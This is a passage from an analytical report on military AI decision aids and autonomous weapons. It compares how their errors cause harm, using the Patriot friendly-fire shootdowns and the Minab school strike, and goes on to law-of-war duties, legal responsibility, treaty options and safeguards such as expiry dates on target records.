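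In her interview with Bateman, Katrina Manson describes two American projects to develop more advanced weapons: Goalkeeper, a flying drone that ships can launch, and Whiplash, which turns jet skis into weapons. She says automatic target recognition had not worked well on such drones. Nobody has comparable casualty counts, so for now the useful comparison is between how errors lead to harm with decision aids and with autonomous weapons.

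### From error to harm

An autonomous weapon works from a target profile, a general description of what it may attack. People set the profile in advance, and the weapon applies it to whatever its sensors find. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from such weapons direct. With decision aids, a person still decides, and they call that risk indirect. Most of the other differences follow from this one.

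| | Autonomous weapon | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error arises | In the target profile, or in the sensors and software during an attack | Anywhere from an old database entry to the damage assessment after a strike |
| How fast it does harm | Often within seconds or minutes | Once somebody acts on it, which may take years |
| Who can stop it | A supervisor, if there is one with a working link and enough time | Any analyst, lawyer or commander who handles the file |
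| What the user must get right | A forecast of what the weapon will meet and do | A judgement of whether the output is true |
| Which controls help | Limits on target type, area and duration; a way to abort | Checks against other sources, time to make them and freedom to reject the output |

Suppose an officer releases an autonomous drone to find and attack military lorries along an empty road for six hours. The officer's assessment may be sound at the start but wrong by the fourth hour, when families fleeing a nearby town reach the road. Checks before launch could not have revealed the families, because they had not yet set out, but a shorter time limit might have saved them.

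The Minab school was wrongly recorded as a military site, so protecting it required the opposite kind of control. Someone had to question the record, because neither an abort button nor a rule confining attacks to the Revolutionary Guard's compounds would have helped.

When an error takes longer to lead to an attack, more people have a chance to catch it, but more people may also base further decisions on it. If an autonomous weapon mistakes one tractor for a tank because of the light, it mostly endangers that tractor's driver. If a scoring program treats civil-defence workers as fighters, the mistake can affect a whole target list before the first attack. But errors in an autonomous weapon's target profile can also spread, because every weapon with that profile shares them.

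Some decision aids leave more room for correction than others. In an expert panel summarised in Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales said that when software only detects objects in satellite pictures, the people who later use the detections can catch mistakes, but that people have much less opportunity to do so when it selects actions. Another panellist, Jurriaan van Diggelen, suggested showing users the advantages and drawbacks of several options instead of only the highest-scoring one, so that they have something to disagree with.

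### Does a human decision make these tools safer?

Human review probably makes a single attack less likely to be wrongful. If a reviewer catches some of a tool's errors and adds none, fewer wrongful attacks result than from an autonomous weapon with the same error rate making the same number of attacks. But the total number of wrongful attacks can still rise if the tool also increases the number of attacks.

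Even when human reviewers catch most of a decision aid's errors, it can lead to more wrongful attacks than an autonomous weapon if it lets a force handle many more targets. Suppose both misidentify 5% of their targets. If the autonomous weapon carries out 100 attacks, 5 are wrongful. If the decision aid proposes 100 targets and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 2 wrongful attacks go ahead. But if the aid lets the force handle five times as many targets, 25 of the 500 proposals are wrong, reviewers stop 15 of them, and 10 wrongful attacks go ahead. That is twice as many as with the autonomous weapon, although any given attack is less likely to be wrongful (about 2% against 5%).

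Let k be the growth in the number of proposed targets and m the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the two systems have the same error rate, the decision aid leads to more wrongful attacks whenever:

k × m > 1

In the example, 5 × 0.4 = 2, so wrongful attacks double. The table shows the number of wrongful attacks with a decision aid for other combinations. With an autonomous weapon, the number is always 5.

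| Proposed targets | Reviewers catch 60% of errors | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Tenfold growth is realistic. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, though it does not explain the baseline. Israel struck nearly eleven times as many targets per day in Gaza in the first weeks of the 2023 war as it did in the 2021 war. With ten times as many targets, reviewers have to catch 90% of the errors just to do as well as the autonomous weapon in the example.

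The two terms in the formula also tend to rise together. If the same staff review five times as many targets, they have a fifth of the time for each and will probably miss more errors. If they caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, the 500 proposals would lead to about 18 wrongful attacks instead of 10.

Errors in a source that every reviewer trusts also limit what reviewers can achieve. If half of all errors are of this kind, even the best reviewers can offset at most a doubling in the number of targets; if a tenth are, they can offset at most a tenfold increase. Beyond those limits, wrongful attacks will exceed the autonomous weapon's total unless reviewers get another source or the tool makes fewer errors.

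A more accurate tool can reverse the result. If the error rate were 2%, 10 of the 500 proposals would be wrong, reviewers would miss 4 of them, and the decision aid would do slightly better than the autonomous weapon.

### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is the attacks that would have happened anyway. Suppose that without the software, the force would have used slower methods to carry out 300 attacks, 3% of them wrongful. That makes 9 wrongful attacks, so the tool has added one wrongful attack, not ten. The older methods had their own dangers. A report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the process without Maven as manual and full of potential for error, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

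The comparison also favours the autonomous weapon by limiting it to 100 attacks. Blanchard and Bruun explain that armed forces want autonomous weapons for their speed, reach and endurance, and for places where a radio link would fail. A force that used them for 500 attacks would commit 25 wrongful ones, compared with 10 for the reviewed decision aid. The calculation is a reason not to assume that review makes up for volume, but it is a poor argument for removing the reviewers.

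Assuming the same 5% error rate for both is also artificial, because a weapon that looks for warships in an empty sea and a program that looks for fighters in a crowded city are unlikely to be wrong equally often. Wrongful attacks also vary widely in how many people they kill. A small drone that hits the wrong car may kill two people, while the two missiles at Minab killed at least 157.

However, looking only at the risk per attack misses how decision aids affect the overall level of violence. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the panel that Woodcock summarised, urged people to consider that effect even if each use complies with the law.

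### One missile system, two modes

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles, can work either as a decision aid or as an autonomous weapon. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to show that which category a system falls into can depend on its settings and orders as much as on its hardware. Klonowska instead classifies systems by whether their software has the capacity to connect its decisions to the use of force, which puts the Patriot in the same category in both modes.

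*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist with the Patriot missile system. Hawley was told that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic, where targets are much easier to misidentify. The Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode in combat. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army grew confident in the automatic mode. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a specialist who later investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him he had predicted everything that happened.

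Humans played quite different roles in the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed without the airmen knowing. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched, killing both airmen. Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, meaning that the battery lacked its own communications equipment and had a poor view of the wider airspace, not that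 the missile launched itself.

On this account, a decision aid was wrong, and the people who believed it shot down the Tornado while acting within the rules. US Central Command's investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

Commanders responded by having Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before anything fired. The system could stay in automatic mode. About a week and a half after the Tornado's loss, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that an officer at battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the system needed only a ready launcher to fire, and it did. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor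 hit a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

A person took the extra human step without realising that it was the decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair because in both cases the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

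Ding (2024) instead attributes the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented the malfunction. The Tornado inquiry gives this some support. It found the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles much too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. A crew can't correct such criteria in a minute. But better training might have led the crew to doubt the label, and the F/A-18 might have survived if the officer had known what the order would do. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since Hawley also complains that developers test how people use a system only when it is too late to redesign it.

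The number of opportunities for error also mattered. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough for two shootdowns. A test of a few thousand cases would almost certainly have missed an error that rare.

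The Patriots protected the troops. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, in which people who insisted on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed. Requiring human approval in such an attack could get people killed.

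The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was coming at them. Staff who plan strikes on buildings rarely have that excuse for rushing. Central Command says that AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds, as Manson relates in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), and at least part of that haste is a choice.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission. The Army later added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Misidentification remains a problem in air defence beyond Patriot. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according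 to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

All of these aircraft belonged to forces that badly wanted to protect them and had systems to identify them, but civilians near a target have no equivalent system to identify them.

### When approval becomes routine

A decision aid can end up working much like an autonomous weapon without anyone changing a setting. Hawley concluded from his experience with Patriot that an automated system is in effect fully automated if its crew is poorly trained, whatever the rules require of them. He thought Patriot training was still too short after the Army revised it. For Maven, the Army has been developing a standard eight-hour operator course (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Eight hours may be enough to learn the screens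 and menus, but it seems very little for learning when the output is likely to be wrong.

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had picked them. GZERO Media (2026), which reports the story, adds that the military says commanders always make the final decision. These accounts can both be true, because accepting a target on a screen is not the same as ordering a strike. But if the commander assumes the targeter has checked a target when the targeter has only clicked "accept", the final decision may be the first time anyone considers the target properly.

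Blanchard and Bruun call decision aids "de facto" autonomous weapons when their users passively approve what the system recommends. In the formula, m is then 1, meaning that reviewers miss every error, so wrongful attacks grow in proportion to the number of targets. Decision aids can also be technically close to autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that link decision aids to fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically for the user. They also cite Israel's Gospel, where a person formally authorises each strike but the process reportedly minimises the gap between recommendation and attack.

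Even careless approval differs from autonomy because people can still intervene. A commander who becomes worried can order staff to slow down the next day. There is also usually some time between approval and impact, in which a pilot or an analyst watching the video may notice a child. People have neither chance to intervene with an autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link.

In one respect, though, nominal review may be more dangerous than none. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon knows that nobody will check its targets, and so has a reason to keep it away from civilians. Pentagon planners, for example, would accept weaker algorithms in an emptied stretch of sea than in a city. Militaries already use decision aids in cities, partly because they can point to a person who approves each target. If that person only clicks "accept", the force is running the risks of striking in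 a city without the check that helped justify them.

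## What does the law of war require of people who rely on these tools?

The law of war has no separate rules for decision aids, so a commander who accepts a tool's recommendation has the same legal duties as one who works from paper files. The ICRC stresses that the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks must comply with the law, and that a system can't do this for them. Their main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

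| Duty | Articles | What people must do | How a decision aid could lead them to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Aim attacks only at fighters and military objects | The database lists a school as a barracks |
| Precautions | 57 | Take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian | Staff treat the absence of a warning as a check |
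| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | The harm estimate leaves out families sheltering in the building |

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, among them Britain, France, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they consider them binding. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) concludes that the duty to verify targets is probably customary, both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups. If so, the duty applied to American planners in Iran and Somalia and to Israeli officers in Gaza.

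Customary law has no agreed text, so its details are easier to dispute. For example, the Protocol requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school is not being used for military purposes. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual so that commanders must presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither presumption helps much when the record is wrong, because a database entry that reads "naval facility" is itself information indicating a military target.

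### When may a commander rely on the output?

No commander can personally check every fact behind an attack, and the law doesn't require it. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools for parts of the required assessment, but that this use has limits because people must keep control of the decision. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for someone who attacks solely on the basis of a system's output, without considering the other information reasonably available.

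How much more information the commander must gather depends on what "feasible" means. States have generally taken it to mean practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. According to Wolf, a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, the need for extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or a greater chance that the target escapes. Few rules of war let an attacker use such drawbacks as an excuse. Even here, they excuse a missing check only if the attack would satisfy distinction and proportionality without it.

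Wolf considers a force that can classify targets either with a fast AI tool or with a slower human method that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the force has 100 buildings to classify. The tool would wrongly mark six as military. The slower method would wrongly mark only two, but it would take an analyst two hours per building. If each wrongful strike would kill ten people, the slower method would save 40 lives. For buildings that the force plans to attack next week, twenty analysts could do the work in one long day, so planners would have to use the slower method. But a two-hour delay might be too long for a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town. A commander could then be entitled to act on the tool's detection and a quick look at live video.

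The duty to verify starts long before anyone looks at a recommendation. Wolf divides the work into deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing a method for recognising their members, choosing the features to look for, classifying each person, and later finding that person. A mistake at any of these steps can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that attackers must take feasible precautions at every step. For example, an officer who confirms that a tracked phone is in the right house has not checked whether it now belongs to the target's brother. This reading would also cover officers who choose a scoring system's inputs and threshold. It less clearly covers a vendor's engineers, because Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

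In 1999 a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. A committee later reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to Wolf, it said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets and have their forces use the available technical means to identify them. Better software can therefore raise the legal standard. If a program can compare old and new images of 1,000 sites overnight, a force that owns it will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

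Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that a force can't use time pressure to excuse missing checks if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method. This is persuasive where speed is merely convenient, but harder to apply where speed has real military value, as in a surprise attack meant to destroy missiles before the enemy can launch them. Even then, the need to hit the missiles quickly doesn't make every building on the first day's target list urgent.

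### Can a confidence score verify a target?

The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough, as a percentage or otherwise.

Human Rights Watch objects to substituting probabilities for legal assessment. A user who sees "92% hostile" often can't tell what data produced the number or how reliable it is, and so applies the law to a description of the battlefield that they can't check. Human Rights Watch fears that civilian protection will weaken as armed forces get used to this. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, similarly warn that using these tools to identify, select and nominate targets may limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

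Wolf's approach allows more use of statistical evidence. If verification is meant to make mistaken attacks on civilians less likely, then the error rates of both tools and human analysts are relevant, and a well-tested tool might be the better way to verify some targets. Wolf also describes an argument, made by Israel among others, that one should judge the whole targeting process, in which officers verify targets as they would without AI.

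A score is evidence only about the question that developers trained the system to answer. Even if a program correctly gives a 99% chance that a man works for Hamas, he may be a civilian employee and not a lawful target. People have to make that legal decision separately, and Wolf sees no sign that Lavender played any substantial part in making it. The score also has to be accurate in the conditions where the system is used, and the US Air Force program's stated confidence was not.

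An officer can't decide when to stop checking from a score alone, even an accurate one. Suppose a system is right about 90% of the people it marks. An officer who attacks all of them knows that about one in ten is a civilian, but not which ones. If watching each house for an hour would expose half of the mistakes, and the targets are not about to attack anyone, the officer has to order it. The same 90% might be enough for a single target who is preparing an attack and can't be checked further. A force that approves strikes on everyone above a threshold has therefore skipped a legal step unless someone also considers what further checks are feasible.

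Estimates are more widely accepted in proportionality assessments. The ICRC notes that commanders in some states use computerised casualty estimates as one source of information. But no formula determines whether ten expected civilian deaths are excessive in an attack on a particular headquarters, which is why Dorsey objects to casualty cut-offs that replace judgement. If a building is wrongly identified as a barracks, a proportionality assessment won't catch the error, because the commander will weigh the expected deaths against the value of attacking a barracks.

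### The legal findings on Minab

The strike on the Minab school is a clear test of the duty to verify, because planners chose a fixed building in advance and a recent picture would have shown a playground. In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission's independent experts interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video. According to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*, they found breaches of distinction and precaution, and classified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. They reached a similar conclusion about a strike that hit a sports complex in Lamerd the same day. US Central Command denies carrying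 out the Lamerd strike.

The UN mission concluded that a school building was the intended point of impact, which Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes as a finding that the United States had intentionally targeted the school. However, the case depends on recklessness, and the mission did not need to show that planners knew they were aiming at a school. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission as finding that the United States was aware of a "substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target to be worse than negligence.

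The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility and the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). In June, President Trump had said "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That would answer an accusation of deliberate killing, but not one of recklessness. None of these statements addresses whether anyone checked the record.

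Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) praises the fact-finding mission's report as painstaking but rejects its analysis of war crimes, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case by saying more. One difficulty is deciding which crime to allege. An indiscriminate attack is typically one not directed at a specific military objective, such as scattered fire into a town, but these missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen. The crime of attacking a civilian object fits the strike better, but the statute of the International Criminal Court covers it only if the attack is intentional. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians in its case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav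 Galić. A prosecutor would therefore have to settle which standard applies before arguing about the evidence.

The mission inferred recklessness partly from statements in which Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm, but these statements are weak evidence of what the officer who approved this target knew. The press reports that commanders approved sites despite warnings about outdated records would be much stronger evidence if the Pentagon's inquiry confirms them. According to The Straits Times, the mission also reported that the United States had relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other accounts instead describe an old entry that listed the site as a naval building or a factory. A fresh satellite picture could have corrected that entry, but verifying a commander's presence takes recent surveillance.

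Whether a risk was "substantial" may depend on whether one looks at a single strike or the whole target list. Suppose 1 in 200 outdated records conceals a civilian site, and commanders approve 500 such targets without a fresh check. The risk for any one target is only 0.5%, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 500 is a civilian site. The United States could reply, as the committee on NATO's bombing wrote, that precautions which work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. That defence is less convincing if commanders knowingly skipped the check than it would be if the failure at Minab had been a rare slip in a careful process.

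A state can break the law of war without any individual having committed a war crime. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the strike violated the law. They address US accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Human Rights Watch called the attack unlawful in a March statement and said that the United States had apparently failed to take all feasible precautions (*Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end*, 2026).

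Going by the published accounts, staff probably had time to recheck the old records before the attack, because the building wasn't going to move. The United States could argue that it needed its analysts to find mobile missiles, which threatened its own forces. That would explain why staff left rechecking the site until last, but not why commanders attacked it on the first day without a check.

Like any state, Iran also had a duty to keep civilians away from military sites as far as feasible, and this school stood beside one. But a defender's failure does not release the attacker from the duty to verify. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that the law requires taking the strike seriously in order to learn, reform and prevent the next failure. Outsiders can't assess whether this is happening while the inquiry remains secret.

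### Who answers for the mistake?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever of its officers made the mistake. The United States could therefore owe reparations for an unlawful strike even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Criminal responsibility is much harder to establish, because a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or intended. When software combines many people's work, each of them may have a plausible defence:

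| Contributor | What they could have changed | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the target database | The outdated entry | Did not choose the target or know that an attack was coming |
| Software vendor | What the screen showed about the entry's age | The government was responsible for the data |
| Analyst or lawyer | The assessment of the file | Followed the procedure and reasonably trusted the record |
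| Commander | The approval | Relied on staff whose job was to check |

Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Decision aids may make it worse because they can influence a case at several points, and investigators may be unable to work out why a system produced a particular output.

The Belgrade embassy case, which did not involve AI, ended in much the same way. The committee advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because planners had given them the wrong target. It also advised against charging senior leaders, because officials at another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

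Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But this requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and five people who were each slightly careless may not have committed one. For vendors, Human Rights Watch cites the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflict zones. Secret contracts also make it harder for a victim's family to learn which company's product played a part.

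The commander's defence is the weakest of the four when the file shows that a record is old, because the commander can refuse to approve the strike until somebody checks it. The defence is much stronger when the system hides the record's age. In that case, holding only the commander responsible would give the database's owner little reason to correct the next outdated entry.

### Does software that is not a weapon need a legal review?

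Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has long reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun consider it less clear whether decision aids do, especially individual software components, and say that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

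The ICRC argues that states must review decision aids that form part of a weapon system or of the process for using one, because such software can affect the "method" of warfare. It wants reviewers to consider how people behave when using the software, including automation bias, and to repeat the review when the software changes or a force uses it in a new way. For other decision aids involved in using force or detaining people, it recommends a review, at least as a matter of good practice.

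The ICRC's view makes sense for a program that recommends whom to attack, because its recommendations can affect civilians more than the choice between two similar bombs. It is harder to decide which other tools the view should cover, since weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence how forces use weapons. Frequent updates are another problem. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with ChatGPT and Grok, the ICRC's standard would presumably have required a new review if the change affected how the system worked.

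Reviewers may also have little time or evidence. Human Rights Watch gives the example of ASGARD, a British targeting system meant to shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The government contracted for it in January 2025, and forces deployed a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. Testing a prototype in an exercise is sensible, but Human Rights Watch warns that forces elsewhere are using AI systems in war before anyone has reliably established how they perform. A review examines a system in general, so it would not find one false entry among thousands of targets. But it could establish whether the system warns users about old records and whether users understand what the system does not check.

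### Would new rules reach these tools?

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them, but left open whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Blanchard and Bruun note that the talks' mandate covers only autonomous weapons. Rules with that scope would cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode but probably not Maven, as long as a person approves each strike. Such rules could even encourage a force to keep a person who only clicks "accept", so that the system stays outside them.

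UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, covers military AI in general, including decision aids. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views, but it creates no new duties for people who approve targets. A follow-up, resolution 80/58, led to informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, fits these tools better. It expressly includes decision support systems and calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. But it isn't binding, and the US later spread Maven across its forces without a formal training programme. Human Rights Watch also criticises such declarations for abstract language about "responsibility"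 that may obscure states' existing legal duties.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for states to deal with decision aids:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add them to the talks on autonomous weapons | Diplomats already have years of expertise on human control | The talks are not specifically about AI, and decision aids have many more uses |
| Start a separate process | States could address data, surveillance and over-reliance directly | It would take time and money, and its rules might conflict with those for autonomous weapons |
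| Take no specific approach | States keep flexibility and can discuss military AI as a whole | The results would probably be too general to reduce particular risks |

They recommend that states consider a dedicated process but say any of the three options is defensible. The November decision arguably makes the first option less attractive, because experts with two years to agree on autonomous weapons will have little time to consider a much wider range of software.

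Human Rights Watch, with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states meet several conditions, including reliable and lawfully collected data, explainable and traceable systems, and a pace of work that people can mentally keep up with. Human Rights Watch also asks states to disclose at once how they use AI in attacks.

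A moratorium would put the burden of proof on armed forces, which hold nearly all the evidence about how these systems perform. But its scope is unclear. If an AI program detected a vehicle that three analysts then studied for a day, states would surely disagree about whether AI was the "basis" for the attack. A broad reading could also discourage tools that warn of people near a target. Staff would go back to slower methods that have killed civilians too, and a moratorium would not have corrected the false record at Minab.

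The ICRC proposes narrower limits. It wants a binding treaty for autonomous weapons, but for decision aids it mainly recommends that forces use them only for tasks and settings for which they have been rigorously tested and reviewed. It would also bar them from nuclear command and control, and forbid forces to feed the tools' recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. States could adopt these limits without waiting for a treaty, but outsiders could not tell whether a force was following them unless it published its tests.

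## Which safeguards would catch the errors?

Armed forces could adopt most safeguards without waiting for a treaty, but each one catches only some kinds of error. Reviewers given more time will still miss a false record if they all trust it, and even a perfect database won't stop a commander from accepting ten civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
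|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates that block a strike | Outdated records | Warnings without a block failed at Minab | Analysts' time; some targets have to wait |
| Linked databases | Corrections that never reach the target list | An analyst's 2019 remark about the school never reached commanders | Years of software work |
| Automatic checks against maps, listings and images | Civilian sites missing from the database | Public sources showed the school | False alarms and false reassurance |
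| Age, source and uncertainty on screen | Misplaced confidence | Mixed | Clutter |
| Judging before seeing the system's answer | Following wrong advice | Experiments used it but did not test it separately | Minutes per target |
| Reviewers with separate sources | Errors that all reviewers share | Mostly arithmetic | Skilled staff |
| Limits on approvals per hour | Rushed review | Indirect | More reviewers or fewer strikes |
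| Seeded test errors | Reviewers who have stopped noticing mistakes | Practice in airport security | Reviewers' time |
| Testing in the place of use | Models that fail in new surroundings | Strong: Maven's scores fell in new places | Local data, collected before a war |
| Logs and a pause after grave harm | Repeated mistakes | Indirect | Delayed attacks |

### Expiry dates and linked databases

The Pentagon's software warned users about old target records before the strike on Minab, and commanders approved the site anyway. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN, according to Aydogan. Once a record's expiry date passes, the system should therefore keep the target off the strike list until an analyst confirms what the place is now.

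Commanders would want an exception for urgent targets, such as a missile site that is about to fire. But if a senior officer's approval is enough, the exception recreates the rule that reportedly failed at Minab. A stricter rule would require the officer to record a reason specific to that target, and a general shortage of time would not count. Staff could also renew a date without looking at anything, so the system should require a recent image and a short statement of who uses the building.

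A recent image alone may not be enough to catch an error. The Los Angeles Times cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery of the Minab site. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the school already had separate walls and play markings in its yard, so it may already have shown a school. Analysts have to look for signs of civilian life, not just confirm that the building is still standing.

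The number of analysts needed depends on how often records expire. If a force keeps 10,000 fixed targets and each check takes two hours, yearly checks would occupy about 12 full-time analysts, and checks every 90 days about 48. Two hours is probably too little for difficult sites, as the long update for North Korea suggests. A force could save work by setting short expiry periods for buildings in towns and longer ones for a radar on a mountain.

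Linking the databases would address a different failure, in which someone learns the truth but the people choosing targets never hear of it. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" and warns against relying on local databases, according to the Los Angeles Times. But new software will not correct old entries. Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS. Linking databases can also spread a false entry to more users, so analysts' disagreements should be shared along with their conclusions.

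### Checks against maps, listings and pictures

Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public sites such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon introduced an AI effort along these lines in June 2026. Such a check would fill a gap, because Albergotti found that the military's AI was mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones already on a list.

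Such a check could take little time. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten civilian sites. If the software flags eight of those sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 targets, analysts have about 58 cases to examine. At two hours per case, ten people working 12-hour days could finish in one day, while examining all 1,000 targets would take them more than two weeks.

Reviewers may mistake an unflagged target for a safe one. Suppose that without software they would have found five of the ten civilian sites. If they stop looking once the software arrives, they miss the two sites it missed, which is still better than missing five. But if the software finds only four of the ten, they miss six, one more than they would have without it. A force therefore has to know how well the check works before it lets people rely on it. Centcom's staff reportedly relied on a check that did not exist.

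Public sources can also be incomplete or false. A small clinic may not appear on any map, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school. Analysts should therefore investigate a flag rather than treat it as proof. Live searches might show a website's owner which places a force plans to attack. Analysts can avoid this by searching stored copies of maps and directories, but those copies go out of date too.

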